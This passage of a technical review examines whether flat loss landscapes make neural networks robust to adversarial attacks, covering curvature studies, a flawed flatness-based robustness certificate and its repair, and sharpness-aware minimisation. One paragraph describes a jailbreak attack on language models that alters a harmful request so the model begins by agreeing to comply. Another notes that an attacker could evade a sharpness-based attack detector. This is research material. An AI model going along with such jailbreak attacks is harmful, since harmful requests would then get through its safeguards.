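Feng and Paudice observed nearly the opposite. They trained networks with a constant step size η, using full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set and so has no sampling noise. In ordinary training of this kind, the largest eigenvalue climbs to 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern called the edge of stability. With a step size of 0.01, it would hover around 200.

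In adversarial training, the eigenvalue also climbed at first, but then it began to oscillate and drift downwards, ending well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice saw this with different architectures, datasets and attack methods, and the eigenvalue in their simplified mathematical model also settles well below 2/η. So late in training, the adversarially trained network is flatter than the ordinary one, though its eigenvalue comes from the robust loss and the ordinary network's comes from the clean loss.

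### Which conflicts are real

In all of these studies, the researchers measured the ordinary network's Hessian on the clean loss. The second column gives the loss they used for the adversarially trained network.

| Study | Loss | Normalisation | Data | Optimiser | Stage of training | Adversarially trained network is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Clean | None | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | SGD with momentum | 5 or 10 adversarial passes after 100 ordinary ones | Flatter |
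| Liu and colleagues | Robust, inputs fixed | By size of loss, not of weights | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Adam on MNIST, SGD with momentum on CIFAR-10 | After 100 or 200 passes | Sharper |
| Yamada and colleagues, theorem | Robust, attack follows weights | Equal weight norms | Any that meet the assumption | None | Zero gradient on each example | Sharper |
| Yamada and colleagues, networks | Robust, new attack at new weights | By filter | CIFAR-10, SVHN | Not stated | After training | Sharper |
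| Xu and Zhang | Robust, inputs fixed | None | Mainly CIFAR-10 | SGD with momentum | All 200 passes | Much sharper late on |
| Feng and Paudice | Robust, inputs fixed | None | Several datasets | Full-batch gradient descent | Whole course | Flatter late on |

The best-known conflict, between the flatter networks reported in 2018 and the sharper ones reported in 2020 and 2021, mostly disappears because a network can have both a flatter clean loss than its ordinary counterpart and a sharper robust loss. The inequality between the two losses allows this.

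That doesn't explain why Xu and Zhang's results conflict with Feng and Paudice's, because both studies used the robust loss with fixed inputs. The step size could explain part of the conflict. Xu and Zhang saw the eigenvalues grow after they cut the step size, which Feng and Paudice never did. Before the first cut, the eigenvalues in the two studies may have behaved similarly. But the eigenvalues of the ordinary networks also differed, ending near zero in one study and hovering at the stability limit in the other. A direct test would train both ordinary and robust networks with full batches and a constant step size, and then cut the step size.

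Whether adversarial training flattens the clean loss itself is the least settled part of the question. The evidence that it does comes from small networks, a weak perturbation limit and a short second stage of training. In Xu and Zhang's ordinary network, the clean-loss eigenvalues on training images fell almost to zero, so an adversarially trained network could hardly be much flatter. If someone measured both kinds of network at the end of a modern training schedule, the robust one might well have the sharper clean loss.

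### How the length of training can reverse the answer

A linear example shows how easily the sign can change. The data behind Models A and B have one feature of size 1 and a hundred of size 0.1. We can train one classifier on them normally and another against attacks that change each feature by up to 0.2. On separable data like these, gradient descent keeps increasing the norm of the weights while their direction settles. Ordinary training settles on the direction with the largest margin, which here is the direction of the input itself. Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial training with any constant step size settles on the direction with the largest margin under attack. The attacker can reverse all the small features, so that direction puts all its weight on the first one, as Model A does.

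The norm of the weights therefore indicates how long the model has trained. This table compares the ordinary classifier at three points in training with Model A at a norm of 4. Worst-case sharpness is calculated with ξ = 0.25.

| Classifier | Weight norm | Clean loss | Largest clean-loss eigenvalue | Worst-case clean-loss sharpness | Right under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.218 | 0.315 | 0.080 | No |
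| Ordinary | 2.83 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.030 | No |
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.011 | No |
| Adversarially trained (A) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.055 | Yes |

Early in training, the ordinary classifier's eigenvalue is nine times A's. The two eigenvalues are equal when the ordinary classifier's clean loss has fallen to A's level, and later its eigenvalue is a fifth of A's. The order also reverses when flatness is measured over the relative neighbourhood, but at an earlier point. Throughout, the ordinary classifier fails on every attacked example and A fails on none.

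### Could flatness identify the robust model?

Adversarial training aims to keep the loss stable when the inputs change, but its objective doesn't require stability when the weights change. A 2024 study of classifiers for particle physics found that adversarial training flattened the loss only in feature space, while SAM flattened it only in weight space.

Whether a robust model has a flatter clean loss than an ordinary one can depend on which loss and images the assessor uses, the learning-rate schedule and how long each model trained, so the sign of the difference doesn't reliably tell them apart. An assessor also usually has no ordinary model trained in exactly the same way to compare against, so the flatness value would have to indicate robustness by itself. Yet changing only the batch size moved the largest clean-loss eigenvalue of one ordinary network from 0.64 to 80 on its training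 images, and a robust model could fall anywhere in that range.

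## Can flatness ever guarantee robustness?

Flatness measurements don't reliably separate robust networks from fragile ones, but a proof might still show that a flat enough loss rules out successful attacks. Walter and colleagues presented the most developed attempt at such a proof at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They concluded that flatness gives "local but not global adversarial robustness", meaning that it limits the effect of very small attacks but not larger ones. In September 2026, Opazo showed that their proof of local robustness omits a term, and that this omission can make the guarantee fail.

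### The curvature of the last layer

The proof concerns only the last layer. The layers before it form the feature extractor φ, which turns an image x into a list of m numbers, the features φ(x). The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix w, with one row for each of the k classes, and softmax turns the resulting k scores into probabilities p₁, …, p_k. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, m is 512 and k is 10.

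Walter and colleagues measure the flatness of this layer by

κ = ‖w‖² × (sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues)

They call κ relative sharpness, because a high value means a sharp loss. It is a simplified form of relative flatness and is never smaller than the exact quantity. For the cross-entropy loss on one image, they derive a closed form:

κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ(x)‖² (1 − p₁² − … − p_k²)

The last factor depends only on the network's confidence. With ten classes, it is 0.9 if all are equally likely, 0.19 if one class has 90% and the others share the rest equally, and 0.02 if one class has 99%. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so κ is the same whether the confident answer is right or wrong.

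Walter and colleagues look only at the last layer because the earlier layers of a ReLU network add no curvature of their own and only pass back what comes from the last one. If the last layer's Hessian is zero, so is each earlier layer's. This fails for transformers, whose attention layers add curvature. Their further claim that every Hessian-based measure is largest in the last layer doesn't follow, because the weights can amplify curvature on its way back. In their own plots for one network, relative sharpness reaches around 40 in the last layer and around 1,500 four layers earlier.

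### From a changed image to changed weights

The derivation turns an attack into a weight change, as in the first-layer construction described earlier, but does so at the other end of the network. It has four steps:

1. An attack moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most δ. Suppose φ is L-Lipschitz, which means that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor L. The features then move by at most Lδ. If their length is at least r, the relative change Δ is at most Lδ/r.
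2. The last layer is fully connected, so some change to its weights of the same relative size Δ has the same effect on the scores. The loss on the attacked image therefore equals the loss on the clean image at slightly different weights.
3. A Taylor expansion around the original weights gives

   rise in loss ≤ Δ ‖w‖ ‖∇ℓ‖ + ½ Δ² κ + remainder

   where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Walter and colleagues limit the remainder to Δ³kmL³/24.
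4. They assume that the weights are at a minimum, so the gradient is zero and the first term disappears.

Substituting Lδ/r for Δ gives their result:

rise in loss ≤ (δ²L² / 2r²) κ + (δ³L⁶ / 24r³) km

The certified radius is the largest δ that keeps the right side of the bound at or below a chosen tolerance ε. If the bound is correct, no shorter attack can raise the loss by more than ε. If the loss stays below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half of the probability, so the decision can't change.

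While the first term dominates, the radius is about (r/L)√(2ε/κ), so a quarter of the sharpness would double it. (The general formula that Walter and colleagues print for the radius contains an algebra slip, because they divide the cubic equation by the wrong coefficient. Solving the equation directly avoids the problem.) As κ goes to zero, the radius approaches a fixed value:

(r/L) × (24ε / kmL³)^(1/3)

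So even a perfectly flat last layer would guarantee robustness only within a limited distance. The theorem assumes inputs are scaled to a length of at most 1, and on that scale the standard 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10 has a length of about 0.031. The limit is 0.078/L with ten classes, 512 features, ε = 0.1 and r = L (about its maximum). If L is 10, the limit is 0.0078, a quarter of the attack's length. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that L is large for most realistic networks and don't present the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

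### Flattening a network without changing its decisions

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues trained four architectures normally on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They then multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. A larger s makes the network more confident, which flattens its loss without changing its decisions.

They first used a weak attack of 25 steps with a Euclidean limit of 0.025, about a seventieth of the standard attack's length. The unscaled ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of the attacked images correctly. As they increased s, the attack raised the loss less, and for large s the increase was close to zero on most images. In the example they plot at s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. They call the flat stretch before the rise a basin.

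This confirms that a flatter loss changes less under a small attack. It doesn't show that the network withstands more attacks, because scaling the last layer can't move the decision boundary. The scaling only keeps the loss near zero until the attack gets close to that boundary, then makes the loss rise more steeply.

Differences between images are more informative. In the unscaled CIFAR-10 networks, images with lower relative sharpness tended to have wider basins, though the tendency was weaker on CIFAR-100. Flatness can therefore help identify the images on which a given network is more fragile.

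But the comparison does not hold between networks. When Walter and colleagues repeated the test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, its basins were about 20 times as wide as those of the ordinary network. Yet this far more robust network had a slightly sharper clean loss, with the last layer's Hessian eigenvalues summing to 1.0, against 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attribute the difference to the robust network's lower confidence.

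Scaling can also make a network look robust when it isn't. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0%. With s = 100 it had 93%, the same as its accuracy on clean images. The scaled networks were not actually robust, because adversarial images made for the unscaled network fooled them in every case. PGD failed because high confidence had made the gradients vanish, as Croce and Hein described. Across the scales, relative sharpness correlated strongly with measured robust accuracy, which anyone relying on plain PGD could have mistaken for evidence that flatness makes a network robust.

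### Flat regions where the network is wrong

The loss can also be flat at an adversarial image. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) measured relative sharpness at each step of a ten-step PGD attack on ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept climbing. In one plot the loss approaches 40, and a loss of 40 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. They named these flat regions uncanny valleys. All four architectures showed the pattern. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a flat one.

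This follows from the closed form. If a network gives the correct class 99% probability on the clean image, the confidence factor there is 0.02. The factor rises to 0.5 at the decision boundary, where two classes are tied at 50% each. If the attack continues until the network gives the wrong class 99.9% probability, the factor drops to 0.002. If the length of the features hasn't changed, the loss is now ten times flatter than at the clean image.

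Adversarial training moves the sharp region further from the image but doesn't remove the flat region beyond it. The 2024 preprint covers eight networks trained with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255. A 20-step attack at 12/255 reached flat regions in the networks trained with small limits, though later than in an ordinary network. In those trained with limits above 5/255, the attack stayed in sharp regions. With 50 steps at 24/255, it reached flat regions in these networks too.

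Walter and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three language models from 2023, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. The attack altered a harmful request to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to comply. On average, Vicuna's loss became sharper and then slowly flatter, the effect was weaker for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. The researchers suspect that stronger attacks would find flatter regions, but didn't test this.

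Low curvature on attacked images is not evidence of robustness either. An ordinary network that fails on almost every attacked image can have a nearly flat loss on both clean and attacked images, because it is confident in its predictions on both.

The difference in curvature may still help to detect attacks. A simple threshold on relative sharpness distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network. Walter and colleagues call this result preliminary. An attacker who knew the threshold could presumably stop the attack at a point where the sharpness looks normal.

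### The missing first-order term

The certificate depends on the fourth step of the derivation, which sets the gradient to zero. Opazo points out that training minimises the average loss, and at a minimum of the average only the average gradient has to be zero. The gradients of individual images can be large as long as they cancel. The cross-entropy loss on a single image with nonzero features has no minimum at any finite weights, because more confidence in the correct label always lowers it further.

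Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all with the input x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The features are the input itself, so L = 1. The last layer has a weight of 0 for class 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693) for class 1, so the network gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. This matches the share of points with label 1, which minimizes the average loss.

The slope of the loss with respect to the second weight is −1/3 for each point with label 1 and +2/3 for the point with label 0. The three slopes add up to zero.

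Now suppose an attacker changes the input of a point with label 1 from 1 to 0.99. The loss rises by 0.00232, from ln 1.5 to ln(1 + 2^(−0.99)). The first-order term accounts for 0.00231 of this, since the slope with respect to the input has magnitude 0.693 × 1/3 = 0.231 and the input changes by 0.01.

The published bound leaves this term out. Here κ is

0.693² × 1² × (1 − 4/9 − 1/9) = 0.2135

With r = 0.99, the bound limits the rise in loss to 0.0000110, but the actual rise is more than 210 times larger. For a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the published certificate gives a radius of 0.0299, but the attack is a third as long and raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

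The artificial conflicting labels only ensure that the average loss has a minimum at finite weights, and they don't cause the problem. On real test images, the network isn't at a minimum of the loss, because it wasn't trained on those images.

High confidence doesn't justify dropping the first-order term either. With two classes, if p is the probability the network gives the correct label, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p). Both shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1. For any change in margin smaller than 2, the first-order term is larger than the second-order term, however confident the network is.

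### A second gap in the bound

Restoring the first-order term does not fully correct the published bound. The weight change in the derivation has length Δ‖w‖, so the third-order remainder should contain ‖w‖³, but the published one doesn't.

A classifier with two features shows the effect. The features are again the inputs, and the two rows of w are (50, 0) and (−50, 0). The image (0.1, 0.995) has length 1 and belongs to the first class. Its margin is 10 and its loss is 0.00005, so the classifier is very confident, and κ is 0.45.

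Moving the first feature from 0.1 to −0.1 is an attack of length 0.2. It changes the margin from 10 to −10 and raises the loss to 10. The published limit on the rise in loss is 0.010, or 0.011 with the first-order term restored. Including ‖w‖³ in the remainder raises the limit to about 471, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

This also undermines the claim that the certified radius approaches a fixed value as κ goes to zero. Scaling up the last layer can make κ arbitrarily small, but the decision boundary in this example stays 0.1 away from the image.

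### One classifier, two certificates

Opazo also objects to κ itself, because adding the same vector to every row of the last layer can increase it without limit while changing no prediction. The certified radius therefore depends on an arbitrary choice between equivalent sets of weights.

In the three-point example, adding 10 to both weights gives 10 and 10.693. This leaves every probability unchanged, but κ increases from 0.21 to 95, and the published limit on the rise in loss increases from 0.0000110 to 0.00486. The same attack still raises the loss by 0.00232, which exceeds the original limit but is within the new one.

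Subtracting the average row from every row gives the lowest κ of all equivalent versions, but the certificate still fails. In the example, the subtraction halves κ and so roughly halves the limit, which means the true rise exceeds the limit by a factor of about 420 instead of 210.

This second fault is small in normally trained networks. In five ResNets that Opazo trained on CIFAR-10, κ began 10% to 12% above its centred value, and weight decay brought it closer to that value during training.

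### A bound without the two faults

Opazo repairs the certificate by keeping the first-order term and replacing κ with a different limit on curvature. If an attack changes the features by d, then

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖ + (D²/8) ‖d‖²

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between any two rows of w. Adding the same vector to every row of w changes neither g nor D.

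The second term comes from an exact formula for the curvature. In any direction, the curvature of the loss with respect to the features equals the variance of the rows' components along that direction, weighted by the predicted probabilities. These components lie within a range of length D, so their variance is at most D²/4, which the Taylor expansion halves. Because this limit holds for every possible prediction, the bound needs no remainder term and doesn't assume that the loss is at a minimum.

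Solving for the tolerance ε gives the certified radius in feature space:

ρ = 2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2))

In the three-point example, the new bound limits the rise in loss to 0.002317, and the true rise is 0.002316. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the radius is 0.00043, about a seventieth of the published radius.

The repaired bound no longer includes the flatness of the loss at the image. D depends only on the weights, not on the network's predictions. A smaller gradient still increases the radius, but even a gradient of zero gives a radius of only 2√(2ε)/D. Scaling up the last layer increases D proportionally, so this maximum radius shrinks, even though κ would eventually fall and make the network look safer.

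### Why the certificate needs the feature map

The radius ρ limits how far the features can move, but an attacker changes the image. Dividing ρ by L, the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, gives a radius for the image. The linear models A and B show how much this image radius depends on L.

We can treat each model's score w·x as its single feature and add a last layer whose rows are 1 and 0. Every clean example then has a feature of 4 or −4 in both models. The two last layers are identical, and so are their gradients and every measure of their flatness.

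The two models differ only in how far an attack can move the feature. The earlier attack, with its limit of 0.2 per input, moves it by at most 0.8 in A and 8 in B. With D = 1 and ‖g‖ = 0.018, the repaired bound gives

A: 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.8²/8 = 0.094

B: 8 × 0.018 + 8²/8 = 8.14

A's loss under attack is therefore at most 0.018 + 0.094 = 0.112. This is below ln 2, so the bound guarantees that A classifies every attacked example correctly. The bound gives no useful guarantee for B, which misclassifies all of them. The information that distinguishes A from B comes entirely from the sensitivity of the feature map.

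This sensitivity is easy to calculate for a linear model. For a deep network, Walter and colleagues note that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. They describe global estimates as usually too loose to be useful, and local ones, which apply only near a given image, as impractical to compute. A good local estimate would already provide most of what a robustness certificate requires.

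### The test on five trained networks

Opazo checked whether the missing term matters in practice on the five CIFAR-10 ResNets, using 2,048 test images. That gives 10,240 pairs of a network and an image. For each pair, Opazo moved the last layer's input features in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by a small fraction of their length:

| Change, as a share of feature length | Pairs where the loss rose more than the curvature term allows | Omitted term ÷ curvature term (median) | Repaired limit ÷ actual rise (median) |
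|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The omitted term matters most for the smallest changes, where a local guarantee should be most reliable. Even for a change of 1%, it is about as large as the term Walter and colleagues kept.

Opazo also calculated a certified radius from the curvature term alone, for a loss tolerance of 0.10. The certificate was wrong for 24.43% of the pairs, where a change within that radius raised the loss by more than the tolerance.

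The repaired bound held in every case, but the last column shows that it quickly becomes loose. At a change of 1%, it allows a median rise 38 times larger than the actual one. The test also covers only changes to the features, and Opazo didn't estimate L for these networks, so it doesn't show how large an attack on the image the bound could certify robustness against.

### How much of "local but not global" is left

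Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026, a few weeks after Opazo's paper. The counterexample is short enough to check by hand, so although a reply could add assumptions or replace the bound, the theorem as stated would still be false.

So the claim that low relative sharpness guarantees local robustness currently has no valid proof. Any continuous classifier withstands small enough changes to an image that isn't exactly on a decision boundary, so some local robustness is trivially guaranteed. The theorem was meant to show that flatness determines how large these changes can be. The repaired bound on their size depends instead on the gradient, the distances between the rows and the Lipschitz constant.

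The closed form for κ is correct as an upper bound on the exact relative flatness, but the bound can be very loose. In small transformers that Opazo trained on modular addition, even the centred version was more than 100 times the exact value. The experiments don't depend on the faulty theorem, so the measured link between flatness and basin width within one network is still valid, as is the observation of flat regions around confidently misclassified images.

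Those flat regions support the conclusion that flatness doesn't give robustness against larger attacks. Walter and colleagues add that a network can only stay robust beyond a small neighbourhood if its loss has high curvature away from the data. Their attacks on adversarially trained networks fit this claim, because the attack path stayed in sharp regions for longer. But every classifier has a ridge of high curvature along each boundary between classes, so the presence of sharp regions doesn't distinguish a robust network. Robustness depends on how far the ridge is from the image, and the curvature at the clean image doesn't determine that distance.

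In their discussion, Walter and colleagues recommend assessing the feature extractor separately from the classifier's confidence, because the usual curvature measures mix the two. The repaired bound supports this recommendation, since it can certify an image only with an independent limit on how far an attack moves the features.

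## Does making the clean loss flatter make a model robust?

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, from studies that trained networks in various ways and then compared sharpness with robustness. A more direct test is to train a network specifically for a flat clean loss, without using attacked images. If flatness produces robustness, this network should withstand more attacks than an ordinary one. Such networks do withstand more attacks when the attacks are very small, though flatness may not be the reason. At the standard limit of 8/255, they fall far short of adversarially trained networks.

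### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM replaces each ordinary gradient step with two. For every batch of images, it first computes the gradient of the clean loss and moves the weights uphill by a fixed distance ρ:

ν = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes the gradient again at the shifted weights, and uses it to update the original ones, with learning rate η:

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ν)

The first step estimates the worst weight change within a ball of radius ρ, and the second lowers the loss at that point. The two training objectives look much alike:

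SAM: minimise over w the value of max over ‖ν‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ν)

Adversarial training: minimise over w the value of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) ]

SAM needs two gradient computations per batch. Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD needs eleven.

### The gain shrinks as attacks grow

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a close relative of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 passes. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

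| Training | Clean images | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 per colour value | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% |

With ρ = 0.4, SAM raises accuracy under attack by 16.5 percentage points at a perturbation limit of 1/255 but by only 6.7 points at 2/255. On CIFAR-100, the same setting raises it from 13.6% to 28.3% at 1/255 and from 1.7% to 6.5% at 2/255.

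Wei and colleagues didn't test the networks at 8/255, but their results at 2/255 imply that the SAM network would classify at most 15.6% of images correctly at the larger limit. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and PGD finds only some of the changes that fool the network. The true figure is probably close to zero. The badly overfitted baseline in the 2021 collection still classified 37.2% of images correctly at 8/255, under the stronger AutoAttack.

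Wei and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy must not fall. Their CIFAR-10 results weaken this advice. Adversarial training with a Euclidean limit of 16/255 (about 0.06) gives almost the same clean accuracy as SAM at ρ = 0.4 (94.5% against 94.7%) and four times its accuracy under attack at 2/255. SAM still needs much less compute, and its advantage in clean accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100 (78.7% against 74.8% for the same adversarial training).

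The 2024 paper on the duality between SAM and adversarial training, by Zhang and colleagues, repeats the comparison with AutoAttack and more kinds of network. Most of its attacks may move an image by a Euclidean distance of 32/255, about a fourteenth of the length of the standard attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Ordinary training (SGD) | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
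|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% / 31.7% | 94.7% / 51.8% | 84.5% / 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.5% / 11.4% | 78.7% / 25.4% | 58.3% / 52.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.4% / 2.5% | 57.9% / 10.3% | 32.3% / 27.7% |

The gain also depends on the architecture. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the ResNet improved by 11.9 points under AutoAttack, but a wider ResNet improved by only 2.4 and DeiT, a vision transformer, by 2.9. In a test on film reviews, SAM reduced the success rate of one word-substitution attack on a small language model from 22.7% to 17.1%, and that of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

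SAM came out ahead in both papers, but the sizes of its gains are less certain than they appear in the tables. Both papers report accuracy under ten-step PGD with a Euclidean limit of 32/255 on the same architecture. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under this attack was 51.7% in the first paper and 41.5% in the second, a difference almost as large as some of the gains.

### Could the attacks have failed?

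PGD can miss damaging changes to an image when the loss is very flat around that image or the loss gradient points in a misleading direction. This problem, called gradient masking, made the ordinary network with a scaled-up last layer look robust. SAM might cause it too because it flattens the loss, although it does so over the weights, whereas PGD changes the image.

Training can also make a model look more robust than it is. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks an image with a single large step, and some researchers use it to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. A network can learn to resist that step but remain vulnerable to other attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an FGSM-trained network with 84.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A better single-step method in the same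 paper kept 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack, so running PGD for longer doesn't always reveal how vulnerable a model is.

According to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), gradient masking is unlikely to inflate robustness measured with AutoAttack, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients.

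SAM's gain holds up under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with ρ = 0.4 and a Euclidean limit of 32/255, SAM raises accuracy under PGD from 41.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 17.1 points, and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 20.1 points. If SAM had only hidden the gradients, AutoAttack, the stronger attack, should have removed most of the gain.

According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed to break the particular defence being tested. Neither SAM paper includes one. The omission matters less for SAM than it would for a defence that processes the image first, because SAM adds nothing at test time that an attacker would need to get around. The gain against very small attacks looks real.

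### A simplified model of SAM

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain with the linear model introduced earlier, in which one feature is hard to attack and n weak features lean towards the label by η. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, and the weak ones have random noise of variance 1. If every weak feature has a weight of 1, clean accuracy is highest when the strong feature has the weight

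w₁ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 2η

For p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, clean accuracy is highest at w₁ = 10.99, and it falls slightly faster below this value than above it. SAM maximizes the lowest clean accuracy within a distance ε of w₁, so it chooses a w₁ slightly above 10.99. The classifier then relies more on the strong feature, which makes it more robust.

The direction of this effect is correct, but the published size is wrong. The accuracy curve contains the factor exp(−w₁²/2n). Partway through the proof, Zhang and colleagues replace it with exp(−w₁²), which makes the curve far more lopsided than it is. Restoring the missing 1/2n changes the result from

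1 + ⅔ε² to 1 + ε²/3n

The earlier comparison, in which a SAM radius of 0.41 matched an input limit of 0.01, used the first formula. Under the corrected formula, with 100 weak features, a radius of 0.41 increases reliance on the strong feature by about 0.06% instead of 11%. An 11% increase would require a radius of about 5.8, which is more than half of w₁.

With the corrected shift, a radius of 0.41 improves robust accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points against an attack of 0.05 per feature. A radius in this model isn't comparable with ρ in a deep network, so this result can't be used to predict how much SAM should gain on CIFAR-10. But the model gives no reason to expect a large gain.

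The model's prediction about clean accuracy is also wrong. In the model, ordinary training already finds the most accurate classifier, so SAM can only lower clean accuracy, but in the experiments SAM usually raised it. This is probably because the model's classifier learns from the exact distribution of the data, whereas a real network learns from a limited sample. SAM helps on clean images because the network generalises better from that sample, and it may help on attacked images for the same reason, which the model doesn't account for.

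### Is flatness what helps?

SAM may change which features a network uses, how far images lie from the decision boundary, and how confident the network is. Any of these could affect robustness or its measurement. Neither SAM paper reports these properties or the sharpness of its trained networks, so the experiments show that SAM has an effect, but not that the effect comes from flatness.

Higher clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Models trained with SAM at ρ = 0.4 and with ordinary training are almost equally accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but their accuracies differ by 16.5 points under attacks of size 1/255.

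Higher confidence alone can't explain SAM's robustness gain, because raising confidence can flatten the clean loss but doesn't move the decision boundary. The gain holds up under AutoAttack, so SAM must have moved the boundary, and the flatter loss could be a by-product.

SAM makes no difference to robustness on the data used for Models A and B. Multiplying each example by its label always gives the same vector v, so the gradient of the loss always lies along v. SAM's uphill step therefore moves the weights along v, and the gradient it computes there also lies along v. Starting from zero weights, SAM reaches the same direction as ordinary training whatever the value of ρ, so its classifier also fails on every attacked example.

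Other training choices can also matter about as much as SAM for very small attacks. On CIFAR-10, replacing the Adam optimiser with SGD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 13.9% to 31.7%, nearly as much as the further gain from SGD to SAM. Zhang and colleagues introduce their result by comparing SAM with Adam on CIFAR-100, where accuracy goes from 3.4% to 25.4%. SGD reached 11.4%, so SAM's gain over SGD is about a third smaller than its gain over Adam.

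### Augmentation flattens the loss without stopping standard attacks

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, is another way to flatten the clean loss. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that it improves robustness through flatness if some of the altered copies lie close to the originals. Their theory matches input changes with weight changes, as in the first-layer case, but the match is no longer exact because it relies on a linear approximation of the whole network.

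The theory allows a different weight change for each image, whereas measuring flatness involves applying the same change to all of them. Yoo and Yoon avoid this problem by defining a flat minimum as a region where the loss is constant, and by assuming that it is zero there. If the average loss is zero throughout the region, so is the loss on each image. But cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, so real classifiers don't meet this condition.

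Their experiments measure both flatness and robustness. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and with five kinds of it. AugMix and PixMix blend each image with other versions or pictures, RandAugment applies random distortions, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use a second network to redraw the image. One of their flatness measures is the average loss after random noise in the weights. The last two columns give the error under PGD:

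| Augmentation | Loss with noisy weights | Clean accuracy | Error, Euclidean limit 0.5 | Error, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 90.3% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 95.6% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 95.8% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 95.8% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 80.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| StyleAug | 1.14 | 90.6% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

PixMix has the lowest loss with noisy weights and the lowest error against the Euclidean attack, which supports the theory. But at 8/255 every network misclassifies almost every image, and the three with the lowest loss with noisy weights have slightly higher error than the one trained without augmentation. On CIFAR-100, the error at 8/255 is above 99% for all six networks.

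The flatness column can also mislead, because it contains the average loss at the changed weights rather than the rise from the original loss. A network with a lower clean loss therefore gets a better score even if its loss rises just as steeply. The flatness measures also give conflicting results. DeepAugment's network has by far the flattest loss when flatness is measured by how much random noise the weights can take before the loss rises by a set amount, yet it is among the most fragile.

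Yoo and Yoon didn't use AutoAttack. This doesn't affect the failures at 8/255, because a network is fragile if even a weak attack breaks 99% of images. The improvements against the Euclidean attack are less certain, since a stronger attack might reduce them. This may have happened in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), where two training setups for other image classifiers scored better under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

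In a supplementary experiment, Yoo and Yoon found that adding AugMix to adversarial training made the clean loss flatter but the network less robust. They trained one CIFAR-10 network against FGSM at 8/255 and another against the same attack with AugMix added. AugMix cut the loss with noisy weights from 1.25 to 0.58 and lowered the worst-case measure, but the error at 8/255 rose from 94.6% to 98.4%. The first network was already a poor example of adversarial training, so this is weak evidence about robust models in general.

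### Flattening the robust loss instead

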